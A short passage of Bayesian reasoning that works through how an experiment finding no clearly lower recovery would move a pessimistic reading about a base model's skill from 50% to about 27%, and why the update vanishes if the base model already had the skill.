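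A pessimist should become less confident if the well-controlled experiment does not find clearly lower recovery. That result has a probability of 0.3 under the pessimistic reading and 0.8 under the other reading, so it would lower the probability of the pessimistic reading from 50% to about 27%. But if the base model had the skill all along, both readings would have predicted equal recovery, and the reader should stay at 50%.
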